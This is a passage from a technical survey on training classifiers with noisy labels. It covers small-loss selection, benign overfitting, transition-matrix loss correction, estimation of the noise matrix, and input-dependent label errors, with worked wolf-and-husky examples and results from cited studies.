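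Small-loss selection also relies on the early phase. While the network still favours the true class, a wrong label has a high loss, so training only on low-loss examples removes most of the errors. *Co-teaching* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2018) trains two networks, each of which picks the lowest-loss examples in every batch for the other to train on. A network that trained on its own picks would keep lowering the loss of any wrong label it had let through, and so would keep picking it. The share of examples kept starts at 100% and falls to 1 − ε, where ε is the noise rate, over the first ten passes, before much memorising has happened. On MNIST with 50% uniform noise, this raised the final accuracy from 66% to 91%. The method needs an estimate of the noise rate, and Liu and colleagues point out that it favours easy examples, which have small gradients and contribute little to training. Their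 method keeps all the examples but adds a term to the loss that keeps the network's predictions close to its earlier ones.

### When memorising is harmless

A network can memorise wrong labels and still predict new examples well. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, trained a small transformer from scratch on 40,000 sums of two four-digit numbers, 5% of them with wrong answers. They measured accuracy on the first digit of the answer. By step 4,000 the network gave the correct digit for nearly all the mislabelled sums, although it had never been shown the correct answers. After step 5,000 it began to give the wrong digits it had been trained on. By the end of training it had memorised almost all the wrong labels, but its accuracy on new sums was still nearly perfect.

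Du and colleagues also decoded the network's intermediate layers. For the mislabelled sums, decoding the third of the four layers gave the correct digit about 50% of the time and the memorised wrong digit about 10% of the time. In the last layer, the figures were about 0% and 100%. The network was therefore still doing the addition and then overriding the result for particular sums. Du and colleagues found similar results with 2% and 10% wrong answers, but expect generalisation to collapse at higher noise rates.

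Theorists call it benign overfitting when a model fits wrong labels in its training data and still predicts well on new data, and they know when to expect it in linear models. *Benign Overfitting and the Geometry of the Ridge Regression Solution* (2025) finds that the conditions for two classes with randomly flipped labels are the same as those already known for linear regression. Roughly, the inputs must vary strongly in only a few directions, and weakly in many more directions than there are training examples.

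Suppose a linear model is trained on data in which one feature reveals the class and d others vary by chance. The model can fit a wrong label by putting weight on that example's chance features. On a new input, these weights add a random amount to the score. Summed over n training examples, this random amount is of order √(n/d) relative to the real feature's contribution, provided that feature is strong enough to learn. With 100 times as many chance features as examples, it is about a tenth of the real feature's contribution and changes few predictions. When d is close to n, it can be as large as that contribution.

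We can't predict from this theory whether a given deep network will be safe from label noise. The CIFAR-10 figures above show heavy damage, and pretrained models also differ widely. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) fine-tuned three language models to classify reviews as positive or negative, with some of the training labels flipped.

| Model | Clean labels | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
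|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 91.3% | 90.7% | 88.8% | 75.5% |
| Qwen2 (0.5 billion) | 94.4% | 90.7% | 81.6% | 57.7% |
| Llama-2 (7 billion) | 94.1% | 91.6% | 95.1% | 85.1% |

All of these noise rates are below the two-class tipping point of 50%. At 40% noise, copying the label of the most similar training review would give about 60% accuracy, and Qwen2 did no better. Llama-2 lost only nine points. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a model memorised the labels or failed to learn the task. Llama-2's odd gain at 30% noise also suggests that the figures vary by a few points from run to run.

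One proposed protection is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the pretrained weights and trains small added matrices. Their rank limits how many independent changes they can make. Steele (2026) found in *Why LoRA Resists Label Noise* that adapters of rank 32 or 64 could fit nearly all the training labels of a news task with 40% uniform noise, while those of rank 2 or 4 could not. But in the fine-tuning study, Qwen2, trained with LoRA, lost far more accuracy than GPT-2, which had all its weights trained. The models differ in other ways too, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of LoRA, but adapters evidently don't guarantee robustness.

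### Errors that are themselves a pattern

Early stopping and small-loss selection both assume that the network learns the errors later than the rule. A consistent error is a shared pattern, so the network can learn it just as early. The losses show how the difference disappears. Take ten classes with 40% wrong labels, and a network that has learned the noisy posterior and memorised nothing:

- Under uniform noise, it gives the right label a probability of 0.6 and each wrong one 0.044. The losses are 0.51 for a correct label and 3.11 for a wrong one, so they are easy to tell apart.
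- If all the errors in a class go to one look-alike class, the wrong label has a probability of 0.4 and a loss of 0.92, much closer to that of a correct label.
- If every wolf photographed in snow carries the label "husky", the loss on those wrong labels approaches zero. Stopping earlier doesn't help, because no label in the data contradicts the error.

*DivideMix* uses the loss to separate right labels from wrong ones, but with look-alike errors at a rate of 40%, this failed after ten passes of ordinary training because most examples had a loss near zero. Penalising confident predictions during those passes kept the losses spread out, and the full method reached 93.4% accuracy, compared with a peak of 85.0% for ordinary training. This worked because the right label still outnumbered the wrong one by 60 to 40.

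Labels made by simple rules are harder to repair. Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues used Hausa news texts labelled by word lists. A text that named an African country, for instance, was labelled "Africa". About half the labels were wrong, and BERT lost up to 35 points of accuracy compared with training on clean labels. BERT fitted right and wrong labels at similar rates, and its loss values separated them much less well than under uniform noise. The Hausa set had only about 2,000 training texts, against 108,000 in the English news task, so some of the lost accuracy may come from the smaller dataset.

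Chong, Hong and Manning (2022), in *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, compared different kinds of label error on the same dataset, a collection of tweets with each word labelled by part of speech. They fine-tuned a pretrained model at noise rates of up to 20%. Accuracy on clean labels stayed high under uniform and class-dependent noise, but fell linearly when the errors came from human annotators. Losses on the human errors also overlapped heavily with losses on correct labels. With the harder kinds of human error, accuracy measured on equally noisy test labels appeared to rise as true accuracy fell, so early stopping based on such labels could end training at the wrong point.

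Human errors are not always this consistent. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) collected three human labels for each CIFAR-10 training image and built a set with 40% errors by choosing a wrong label wherever an annotator had given one. Ordinary training reached 77.7% accuracy, nine points less than with artificial errors that had the same transition matrix. But the DivideMix method reached 92.6%, within 0.3 points of its result on the artificial errors, so its selection of low-loss examples still worked. This is probably because the annotators seldom made the same mistake. A majority vote of the three was wrong for only 9% of the images.

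## Errors that depend on the class: transition matrices and their uses

If annotators regularly confuse one class with another, a network can learn to make the same mistake. Class-dependent noise is the simplest kind of structured noise because it can be fully described by a single transition matrix T, where T(i, j) is the probability that an example of true class i is labeled j. If T is known, the errors can largely be corrected for, even in classes where most of the labels are wrong. The main difficulty is estimating T from unchecked labels.

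### A worked example

Suppose annotators label 30% of wolves "husky" and 10% of huskies "wolf", but never make a mistake about cats.

| True class | Labelled "wolf" | Labelled "husky" | Labelled "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Husky | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Cat | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each row adds up to 1. If the three classes are equally common, the noise rate is 13%. To get the noisy posterior of a photograph, multiply each row by the clean probability of its class and add up the columns. For a photograph with clean probabilities of 0.80 for wolf, 0.15 for husky and 0.05 for cat, this gives

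wolf: 0.80 × 0.70 + 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.575

husky: 0.80 × 0.30 + 0.15 × 0.90 = 0.375

and 0.05 for cat, so wolf is still the most probable label. A darker photograph might have clean probabilities of 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05. Its noisy probabilities are 0.455, 0.495 and 0.05, so husky comes out ahead although the animal is more likely a wolf.

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, worked out where the answer changes when there are only two classes. Let ρ₊ be the share of wolves with the wrong label, ρ₋ the share of huskies with the wrong label, and p the clean probability of wolf. The noisy probability of wolf is ρ₋ + (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)p, which exceeds one half only if

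p > (1/2 − ρ₋)/(1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)

With the rates above, the threshold is 2/3. A learner that fits these labels perfectly predicts "husky" for every photograph with p between 1/2 and 2/3, however much data it has. When the two rates are equal, the threshold is 1/2 and the noise doesn't change the predictions.

Photographs that clearly show one animal can tolerate much more label noise. Zhu and colleagues proved that if every input belongs to one class with certainty, the best prediction stays the same exactly when the diagonal entry is the largest in each row of T. Annotators could therefore mislabel almost half the wolves in clear photographs without changing the best prediction.

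### Skewed errors on handwritten digits

Rolnick and colleagues tested whether their result for uniform noise holds when some wrong labels are more common than others. They trained a four-layer convolutional network on MNIST with α = 20, meaning 20 noisy labels for every clean one. With uniform noise, the right label makes up 14.3% of the labels for each digit, and each wrong label makes up 9.5%. A parameter δ controlled the skew. At δ = 0 the noise was uniform, and at δ = 1 the most common wrong label was as frequent as the right one, with the frequencies of the remaining labels decreasing linearly.

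They also varied which wrong labels were common. To find out which digits a network confuses, they trained one repeatedly on a small part of MNIST and recorded its mistakes. In one version, the most common wrong label was the most confusable digit, in another it was the least confusable, and in a third the order was random.

In all three versions, accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise until δ was nearly 1. The random order lowered accuracy slightly more than the confusable order did. Rolnick and colleagues suggest this may be one reason networks often do well on real datasets, where annotators tend to confuse related classes.

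The experiment combined a very high noise rate with a fairly mild skew. Even near δ = 1, the most common wrong label accounted for only a small part of the errors, and the rest were spread over eight other digits. Most MNIST digits are easy to read, so the condition for clear inputs roughly applies, and the right label only has to be the most common. The same noise rate would be disastrous if all the wrong labels for a digit were the same.

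### Why the tipping point can fall to 50%

Oyen and colleagues describe this difference by the spread s, the number of wrong classes that receive errors from a given class. If the errors are even, each of these classes receives a share ε/s. For an input that clearly belongs to one class, the right label has probability 1 − ε, so it stays in front as long as

1 − ε > ε/s, or ε < s/(s + 1)

When s = c − 1, the errors are spread over every wrong class and the tipping point is (c − 1)/c, as for uniform noise. When s = 1, it is 50%, regardless of the number of classes. If the errors are uneven and the most common wrong label receives a share w of a class's errors, the tipping point for that class is 1/(1 + w). With w = 0.8 this is 56%, even if the remaining fifth of the errors is spread over hundreds of classes.

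Oyen and colleagues confirmed on artificial data that the fall in accuracy depends on s and not on the number of classes. They also tested on CIFAR-10, drawing the wrong labels from the s classes that looked most similar. The table gives the results for CleanLab, a method that removes probable errors before training.

| Wrong classes receiving errors (s) | Tipping point | Accuracy, 40% noise | Accuracy, 60% noise | Accuracy, 80% noise |
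|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 83% | 22% | 5% |
| 2 | 67% | 86% | 73% | 8% |
| 5 | 83% | 87% | 82% | 51% |

Accuracy collapses once the noise rate passes the tipping point, and none of the clean-up methods tested prevented this. The 5% accuracy in the top row is worse than random guessing among ten classes because the network has learned the most common wrong label as the answer.

Errors copied from a network's own confusions lie between these cases. In the clothing experiments of *Label Noise Types and Their Effects on Deep Learning*, accuracy was 89% with both these class-dependent errors and uniform ones at a noise rate of 35%. At 55%, accuracy was 80% with class-dependent errors and 87% with uniform ones. At 65%, it was 47% and 85%, respectively.

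The noise rate in these formulas is the rate within a single class, which an average over the whole dataset can hide. If annotators label 60% of the wolves in a balanced ten-class dataset as huskies and make no other mistakes, only 6% of all labels are wrong, but the network will learn to classify wolves as huskies.

Below the tipping point, label noise doesn't change the most probable label for clear inputs. For ambiguous inputs, it can change that label at any noise rate, as the darker photograph shows. Noise can distort the output probabilities for both kinds of input, because cross-entropy draws them towards the frequencies of the recorded labels. With the matrix above, a well-trained network gives an unmistakable wolf a 30% probability of being a husky. If annotators mislabelled only 5% of wolves, that probability would be 5%. Uniform noise also lowers the network's confidence, but it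 doesn't favour one wrong class over another.

### Correcting the loss when T is known

Natarajan and colleagues showed how to change the loss so that the errors cancel on average. Write ℓ(wolf) for the ordinary loss when the label is "wolf" and ℓ(husky) for the loss when it is "husky". Their method replaces these with a corrected loss a for a recorded "wolf" and b for a recorded "husky". The average corrected loss over the annotators' errors has to equal the ordinary loss on the true label:

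(1 − ρ₊)a + ρ₊b = ℓ(wolf)

ρ₋a + (1 − ρ₋)b = ℓ(husky)

Solving the two equations gives

a = [(1 − ρ₋)ℓ(wolf) − ρ₊ℓ(husky)] / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)

b = [(1 − ρ₊)ℓ(husky) − ρ₋ℓ(wolf)] / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)

Suppose the network gives wolf a probability of 0.8 and husky 0.2, so the ordinary losses are 0.22 for the label "wolf" and 1.61 for "husky". If 30% of wolves are recorded as huskies (ρ₊ = 0.3) and 10% of huskies as wolves (ρ₋ = 0.1), the corrected losses are −0.47 for a recorded "wolf" and 1.84 for a recorded "husky". For a wolf, the corrected loss averages 0.7 × (−0.47) + 0.3 × 1.84 = 0.22, and for a husky it averages 0.1 × (−0.47) + 0.9 × 1.84 = 1.61. Both averages equal the ordinary loss for a correctly labelled animal.

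This correction makes the loss vary more from one label to the next. The gap between a and b is the gap between the uncorrected losses divided by 1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋, so it widens as the error rates rise. The table shows this for the same wolf when both classes have the same error rate. The average corrected loss is 0.22 in every row. The last column gives the number of such examples needed to reduce the standard error of the average to 0.1.

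| Error rate in both classes | Loss if recorded "wolf" | Loss if recorded "husky" | Standard deviation | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.05 | 1.78 | 0.5 | 27 |
| 30% | −0.82 | 2.65 | 1.6 | 250 |
| 40% | −2.55 | 4.38 | 3.4 | 1,150 |
| 45% | −6.02 | 7.85 | 6.9 | 4,760 |
| 49% | −33.7 | 35.6 | 34.7 | 120,000 |

At 50% the denominator is zero, the matrix has no inverse, and the labels carry no information about the animal. The error bound that Natarajan and colleagues proved also grows in proportion to 1/(1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋). With equal error rates, this denominator is the relative signal strength κ from the discussion of uniform noise, so the correction doesn't remove the need for more data.

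Their second method only shifts the decision threshold. Answering "wolf" whenever the noisy probability of wolf exceeds (1 − ρ₊ + ρ₋)/2, which is 0.4 in the example, gives the same answers as the clean posterior. The equivalent in training is to weight examples recorded as wolves by 0.6 and those recorded as huskies by 0.4. The threshold is a single number, which a developer can tune on held-out data without knowing either error rate. Researchers have since adapted such corrections to human comparisons.

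In *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016), Patrini, Rozza and colleagues extended the approach to any number of classes with two procedures. Backward correction, which generalises the formula above, computes the ordinary loss for every possible label, then multiplies this list by the inverse of T to get the corrected losses. Averaged over the label errors, the corrected loss equals the clean loss for any network, trained or untrained.

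Forward correction changes the predictions instead. In each training step:

1. The network outputs probabilities for the true classes, say 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05.
2. The procedure multiplies them by T, as in the worked example, to get predicted probabilities for the recorded labels: 0.575, 0.375 and 0.05.
3. It computes the cross-entropy between these and the recorded label. For a recorded "husky" the loss is −log 0.375 = 0.98, compared with 1.90 without the correction.

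After training, the user drops the multiplication by T and reads the network's output directly. The network can now give a clear wolf a probability of 1, because multiplying by T turns this into the 70% and 30% that appear in the labels. Patrini and colleagues proved that with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the best solution is the clean posterior. This guarantee is weaker than the one for backward correction because it covers only the best solution, but the procedure doesn't require inverting T.

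They tested both procedures with errors between similar classes, such as cats and dogs. In the image tasks below, 60% of the labels in each affected class were wrong. The last row is for film reviews, where 40% of the labels were wrong for one sentiment and 5% for the other.

| Task | No correction | Backward, true T | Forward, true T | Forward, estimated T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 53.0% | 93.0% | 97.3% | 64.9% |
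| CIFAR-10 (32 layers) | 53.6% | 74.3% | 87.6% | 77.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 17.1% | 36.8% | 68.4% | 15.9% |
| Film reviews | 58.1% | 82.1% | 80.9% | 73.0% |

With the true matrix, forward correction almost restores clean-label accuracy in the image tasks, even though the noise in the affected classes exceeds the 50% tipping point. The tipping point limits only learners that treat the given labels as correct. Someone who knows that 60% of cats are labeled "dog" can still work out which pictures show cats. Noise below the tipping point can also do a lot of damage, as it does in the film reviews. By the threshold formula, the first sentiment is the more probable noisy label only when a review's clean probability for that sentiment is above 82%.

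Backward correction did worse than forward correction in most of these tests. Patrini and colleagues suspect numerical problems with the inverse, or a change in the shape of the loss that makes training harder. The negative values are another likely cause. As the network assigns a higher probability to a recorded "wolf" label, the corrected loss for that example falls without limit. A network that can memorise individual labels can therefore keep lowering its training loss without learning anything useful.

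Forward correction doesn't prevent memorisation either. When an image is labelled "husky", the loss is still lowest if the network is certain that the animal is a husky. *Label Noise Types and Their Effects on Deep Learning* found that using the true matrix T on CIFAR-100 with 35% class-dependent noise raised accuracy only from 52% to 54%. Memorisation may explain why the gain was so small. Co-teaching, which selects low-loss examples and doesn't use T, reached 57%.

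The gain was also small on real errors. Clothing1M contains a million clothing photographs in 14 classes. Its labels are unreliable, but people have checked some of them. Patrini and colleagues calculated T from 50,000 images that each had both a checked and an unchecked label. Forward correction then raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.8%. Further training on the 50,000 checked labels raised it to 80.4%, whereas a network trained on the checked labels alone reached 75.2%. One fixed matrix probably describes these errors poorly, since some garments are easier to mislabel than others of the same class.

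### Estimating T without clean labels

Most estimation methods look for anchor points, inputs that belong to one class with certainty. If a photograph certainly shows a wolf, its noisy posterior is the wolf row of T. Liu and Tao (2014) used this idea for two classes in *Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting*. In the wolf and husky example, the noisy probability of wolf is 0.1 + 0.6p, which lies between 0.1 and 0.7. Its lowest value in the data is the share of huskies labelled "wolf", and its highest is the share of wolves labelled correctly.

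Patrini and colleagues extended this to many classes. They first trained a network on the noisy labels without correction. For each class, they found the image with the highest predicted probability of that class and used the network's output probabilities for that image as the corresponding row of T. They then trained again with the corrected loss. In most of their experiments, they used the image at the 97th percentile instead of the highest, which may be an outlier.

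The method overstates the noise if the clearest wolf photograph still has a 10% chance of showing a husky, because the estimated row is then 0.64 and 0.36 instead of 0.70 and 0.30. If the network has memorised its labels, its highest probabilities are all close to 1, so the estimated noise is close to zero.

The method also assumes that each class's own label is its most common one. This assumption failed in the CIFAR-100 experiment in the table, where 60% of the images in each class had the label of the next class in its group. The images most likely to have a given label therefore belonged to the wrong class, and the method would have taken them as anchor points. This probably explains why correction with the estimated matrix did no better than no correction.

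De Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification*, argue that anchor-point methods are weak because they rely on estimated probabilities at single inputs. In the worst case, the error of these estimates shrinks only as n^(−β/(2β + d)), where n is the number of examples, d the number of input features and β the smoothness of the posterior. For β = 1 and d = 20, halving the error takes about four million times as much data.

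Their own method averages over many inputs. For each label, it trains a classifier to pick out a group of examples in which as few as possible carry any other label, subject to a minimum group size. The label frequencies in a second, separate part of the group then give an estimate of one row of T. The error has two main parts:

- The sampling error falls with the square root of the number of examples in the group.
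- The bias comes from examples of other classes that slip into the group. The bound multiplies it by 2 divided by a margin, which is the probability that a class keeps its own label minus the highest probability that another class receives that label.

In the worked example, the margin for "wolf" is 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60, so the multiplier is 3.3. With a margin of 0.1 it would be 20. A smaller group is purer but has a larger sampling error, so the group size has to balance the two.

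According to de Juan and colleagues, these are the first guarantees for estimates of T from a finite number of examples. In their experiments on MNIST and a letter-recognition dataset, the new method's error kept falling as the data grew, while the anchor-point method's error levelled off. The new method needs separate classifiers for every class, so it takes a lot of computation when there are many classes, and it can perform poorly on rare ones.

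Another approach uses confident examples instead of anchor points. *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels* (2026) trains a model on a subset of examples that it judges to be clean. It then uses the model's predictions on the full dataset in place of the missing true labels to calculate how often each class receives each label. The quality of the estimate is limited by the quality of the selection. If consistently mislabelled wolves get into the "clean" subset, the model learns the same error, and it appears in T as correct labelling.

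### When the labels determine T

Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because label errors can look the same as real overlap between classes. If the noisy probability of wolf never exceeds 0.7, annotators may be mislabeling 30% of wolves, or even the clearest pictures may have only a 70% chance of showing a wolf. More generally, Li, Liu and colleagues (2021) explain in *Provably End-to-end Label-noise Learning without Anchor Points* that if T is the product of two matrices, we can treat the first as part of the clean posterior and only the second as label noise without changing the noisy posterior.

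Li and colleagues found a condition weaker than the existence of anchor points. With three classes, every noisy posterior is a weighted average of the three rows of the transition matrix T. Plotted as points, the rows are the corners of a triangle that contains all the noisy posteriors. Anchor points lie at its corners. Without them, many triangles could enclose the same data, and Li and colleagues choose the smallest.

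The smallest triangle is the right one if the clean posteriors are "sufficiently scattered". This means that they surround the largest circle that fits inside the triangle of all possible clean posteriors, and that they meet a second, technical condition that rules out rotated triangles. No input has to belong to a class with certainty, but there must be enough inputs for which one of the classes is practically ruled out. The method trains the network and T together, adding a term to the loss that grows with the triangle's size. *DELTA* (2025) uses the same estimator to handle noisy labels when training diffusion models that generate images of a requested class.

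Most datasets record only one label per example, but *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix* (2022) shows that three independent noisy labels per example are necessary and sufficient to determine the error probabilities for individual examples.

### Wrong matrices and methods that avoid T

A moderately wrong matrix often does less damage than no correction. In the two-class example, the true error rates are 30% for wolves and 10% for huskies. Without correction, the network predicts "wolf" only if the clean probability exceeds 0.67. If the estimate for wolves is 20%, forward correction lowers this threshold to 0.58, which removes half the bias. If the estimate is 45%, the threshold falls to 0.38, and the network misclassifies ambiguous huskies as wolves. In both cases the network classifies clear photographs correctly, but its probabilities are still distorted. Patrini and colleagues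 likewise found that small errors in T had only mild effects on accuracy.

Robust losses don't need a transition matrix. Song and colleagues classify them separately from loss correction because they replace the loss with one that is less sensitive to noise, instead of adjusting it for particular error rates. The symmetric losses described earlier are of this kind, but their guarantee for uniform noise depends on the errors being spread evenly. On MNIST with 60% of the labels wrong in the affected classes, Patrini and colleagues got 71% accuracy with two such losses, compared with 65% for forward correction with an estimated matrix and 97% with the true one. On CIFAR-100 without added noise, these losses reached only 51% and 58%, compared with 69% for cross-entropy. *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) calls the need to know the error rates the bottleneck of correction methods and proposes a loss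 that doesn't require them.

Zhu and colleagues conclude from their error bounds that it is often best to ignore the noise, since no method can do much better in the worst case without further assumptions about the errors. Knowing T is such an assumption, so this doesn't contradict the results with the true matrix. On CIFAR-10 with human labels, 40% of them wrong, their linear classifier on DINOv2 features reached 95.7% accuracy without any correction. They estimate that the errors changed the most probable label for at most 4% of the images, which helps explain why such a simple method works. But ignoring the noise leaves the skew in the output probabilities, and removing it still requires an estimate of T.

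## Errors that depend on the input

A transition matrix gives the average rate at which annotators mislabel each class. Real mistakes tend to concentrate on certain inputs, such as dark photographs or unusual breeds, and the average is then a poor guide to how much they harm the network. A noise rate of 10% can come from errors spread evenly across all inputs or from a single region where every label is wrong.

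### One noise rate, two outcomes

Suppose snout length, on a scale from 0 to 10, separates wolves from huskies perfectly, with wolves above 5 and huskies below. The photographs cover the scale evenly. Two datasets of these photographs each have 10% of their labels wrong. In the first, annotators mislabel animals at random. In the second, they label every animal between 5 and 6 a husky and make no other mistakes.

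In the first dataset, 90% of the labels are right at every point on the scale, so a network with enough data puts the boundary at 5 and makes no mistakes on clean test labels. In the second dataset, the labels change at exactly 6. The network learns that boundary and misclassifies every animal between 5 and 6, which is a tenth of the test set. More data only makes the network more confident in the wrong boundary, and it would score 100% on held-out labels with the same errors.

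The transition matrix does not show this. In the second dataset, 20% of wolves are labeled "husky" and no huskies are labeled "wolf". If those errors were spread randomly among the wolves, they would not change any predictions, because every animal in the example is clearly a wolf or clearly a husky.

The noise rate ε limits the damage. A classifier's error rates on the recorded and clean labels differ by at most ε, so the classifier with the lowest error rate on the recorded labels has an error rate on the clean labels at most 2ε above the best possible. With 10% noise and unlimited data, the loss is at most 20 percentage points of accuracy. Annotators would cause almost exactly this loss by mislabelling just over half of the animals between 5 and 7.

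### Five ways of placing errors

Oyen and colleagues tested how much the location of the errors matters. They used the same artificial data as in their experiments on uniform noise, because the true probability of each class is known at every point. Some of the classes overlap and others lie well apart. The network had two hidden layers of ten units each. They placed the errors in five ways:

| Placement | Points most likely to get a wrong label | Wrong label |
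|---|---|---|
| Uniform-x | All points equally | Drawn in proportion to each wrong class's probability at that point |
| Resampling | Points untypical of their class | Same |
| Inverse resampling | Points typical of their class | Same |
| Minimum gap | Points nearest a boundary between classes | The second most probable class |
| Maximum gap | Points farthest from any boundary | The second most probable class |

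Maximum-gap errors did the most harm, lowering accuracy significantly at noise rates of only 10% and 20%. Uniform-x errors had the same effect as class-dependent noise, to within statistical error. With uniform-x errors, the input affects which wrong label is assigned but not the chance of an error, so the harm seems to depend mainly on which inputs are mislabeled.

Errors on the clearest examples do the most damage, because errors near a boundary partly cancel. If 55% of the animals at a point are wolves and 45% are huskies, and annotators mislabel 40% of each, the share of "wolf" labels is 0.55 × 0.6 + 0.45 × 0.4 = 0.51, so "wolf" is still the majority label. Even if "husky" became the majority label, the classifier's accuracy there would fall only from 55% to 45%. At a point where 99% of the animals are wolves, there are almost no huskies to be mislabeled as wolves and offset the errors.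 If annotators mislabel 60% of the animals there, the share of "wolf" labels falls to 40%, and accuracy drops from 99% to 1%. Enough such points together create a new boundary in the middle of a class.

It is less clear how far this carries over to real data. In five dimensions, with up to 50 classes, the maximum-gap errors were again the worst at low noise rates, but the difference between feature-dependent and class-dependent noise seemed to shrink as the number of classes grew. Oyen and colleagues also made feature-dependent errors for CIFAR-10, choosing which images to mislabel by visual similarity. At 20% noise, the results for each of the four robust training methods they compared were less than two points from those with class-dependent noise. At 40%, the gap was sometimes larger. MixUp, which trains on blends of two images, fell from 86% to 78% when the errors went to two similar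 classes. These errors presumably fall mostly on images that resemble another class, so the experiment doesn't test the maximum-gap placement on photographs.

### When errors on close calls are harmless

Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, worked out when input-dependent noise leaves the best classifier unchanged. With two classes, it is enough that at every input both classes have the same flip rate f(x), and that this rate is below 50%. The noisy posterior then satisfies

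noisy posterior − 1/2 = (1 − 2f(x)) × (clean posterior − 1/2)

The factor in brackets is positive, so both posteriors lie on the same side of one half. The best answer for each photograph is therefore the same with or without the noise, even if the flip rate is 0% in daylight and 45% at dusk. The noise does make learning harder. A classifier's excess error on clean labels can be as large as its excess error on noisy labels divided by 1 − 2f_max, where f_max is the highest flip rate. When f_max is 45%, the excess error on clean labels can be ten times the excess error on noisy labels.

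The condition requires error rates to be equal as well as low. If 55% of the animals at some input are wolves, and annotators mislabel 10% of those wolves but none of the huskies, only 49.5% of the labels are "wolf" and the best answer changes to "husky". When two classes are almost equally likely, the best answer is therefore safe from label noise only if annotators don't tend to favor one class.

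Even when both classes have the same flip rate at each input, only a decision threshold of one half stays the same under label noise. Suppose a park ranger wants an alert whenever the probability of a wolf is above 20%. Menon and colleagues show that the matching threshold for the noisy posterior is 0.2 + 0.6f(x), where f(x) is the flip rate at input x. The threshold is 0.2 where there are no errors and 0.44 where 40% of the labels are wrong, so the ranger would need to know the flip rate at every input.

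The noise can also change how inputs rank by their probability of belonging to a class. A photograph with a 90% chance of showing a wolf and a flip rate of 40% has a 58% chance of being labeled a wolf. One with a 70% chance of showing a wolf and a flip rate of 5% has a 68% chance of getting that label, so it ranks higher. Both are still classified correctly, but this kind of error would matter in a reward model, which has to rank responses.

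Menon and colleagues proved that the order survives under what they call boundary-consistent noise. It has three conditions, in addition to the usual one that the two flip rates sum to less than 1:

- The flip rates depend only on a score that puts the inputs in the same order as the clean posterior.
- They are highest where the clean posterior is one half, and don't rise as the inputs become clearer in either direction.
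- The flip rate for wolves minus the flip rate for huskies never increases as "wolf" becomes more probable. Equal rates satisfy this automatically.

This is a plausible model of an honest annotator, who makes more mistakes on harder pictures. The two photographs above break the second condition because the clearer one has the higher flip rate.

They tested such noise on handwritten sixes and sevens, flipping labels more often near the line that best separates the two digits. A simple linear model reached 98.7% accuracy with 16% of the labels flipped, 94.5% with 30% and 82.6% with 39%. The Isotron, an algorithm that also learns how steeply the probability rises across the boundary, reached 98.6%, 95.7% and 87.7% at the same noise levels.

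*Label Noise Types and Their Effects on Deep Learning* looks like a counterexample. The errors in its clothing experiments were also near the boundaries between classes, yet with 15% of the labels wrong, accuracy fell to 84%, compared with 90% under uniform noise. More data didn't help with these boundary errors. At 35% noise, using the full training set instead of a tenth of it raised accuracy from 82% to 89% under uniform noise, but accuracy with the boundary errors went from 77% to 76%.

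The way the errors were made probably explains the difference. The procedure used a trained network to find the images that looked most like another class, then gave them that class's label. The flip rate among the most confusable images can therefore be close to 100%, far above the 50% limit. Each of these images also has one correct class. A shirt that a network nearly classifies as a coat is still a shirt, so each wrong prediction counts as a full error. In the artificial data of Oyen and colleagues, however, neighbouring classes overlap, and even the best classifier gets nearly half of the points on the boundary wrong.

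### What the labels can't settle

A developer who wants to correct feature-dependent errors first has to find them, and in general the recorded labels don't contain enough information. Suppose that in one region of similar photographs, 30% of the labels say "cat" and 70% say "dog". At least three explanations fit:

| What the photographs show | Labelling errors | Share labelled "cat" | Best answer |
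|---|---|---|---|
| Only dogs | Annotators call 30% of the dogs cats | 30% | Dog |
| Only cats | Annotators call 70% of the cats dogs | 30% | Cat |
| 70% dogs, 30% cats | None | 30% | Dog |

More labels of the same kind would measure the 30% more precisely but wouldn't show which explanation is right. The usual assumption that the two flip rates sum to less than 1 doesn't rule out any of them either. Anchor points in other regions could settle the question if the noise depended only on the class, but here it depends on the input, so the error rate in one region implies nothing about the rate in the next.

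Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, formalized this problem in a theorem. They considered data with only three possible inputs. One is certainly a dog and one is certainly a cat, so both classes have anchor points. At the third input, either 62.5% of the animals are dogs and annotators mislabel a fifth of those dogs, or 37.5% are dogs and annotators mislabel a fifth of the cats. Exactly half of the labels are "dog" in both cases, so a learner can only guess, although the best answer is "dog" in the first case and "cat" in the second.

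Let ρ be an upper limit on the sum of the two flip rates at any input, which is 0.4 with these numbers. Im and Grigas proved that for every learning method there is a problem of this sort on which the method's excess error is at least ρ/16, no matter how many noisy labels it has. For ρ = 0.4 this is 2.5 percentage points. They also proved that a method that simply minimises mistakes on the noisy labels has an excess error of at most 3ρ, plus a term that shrinks to zero as the amount of data grows.

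Since both limits are proportional to ρ, they conclude that ordinary training is sufficient without further assumptions. The constants give this conclusion little support. The two limits differ by a factor of 48, and the upper one is uninformative once ρ exceeds a third, because it is then above 100%. A correction method could therefore be several times better than ordinary training without contradicting the theorem. The theorem does rule out a method that always finds the best classifier from noisy labels alone.

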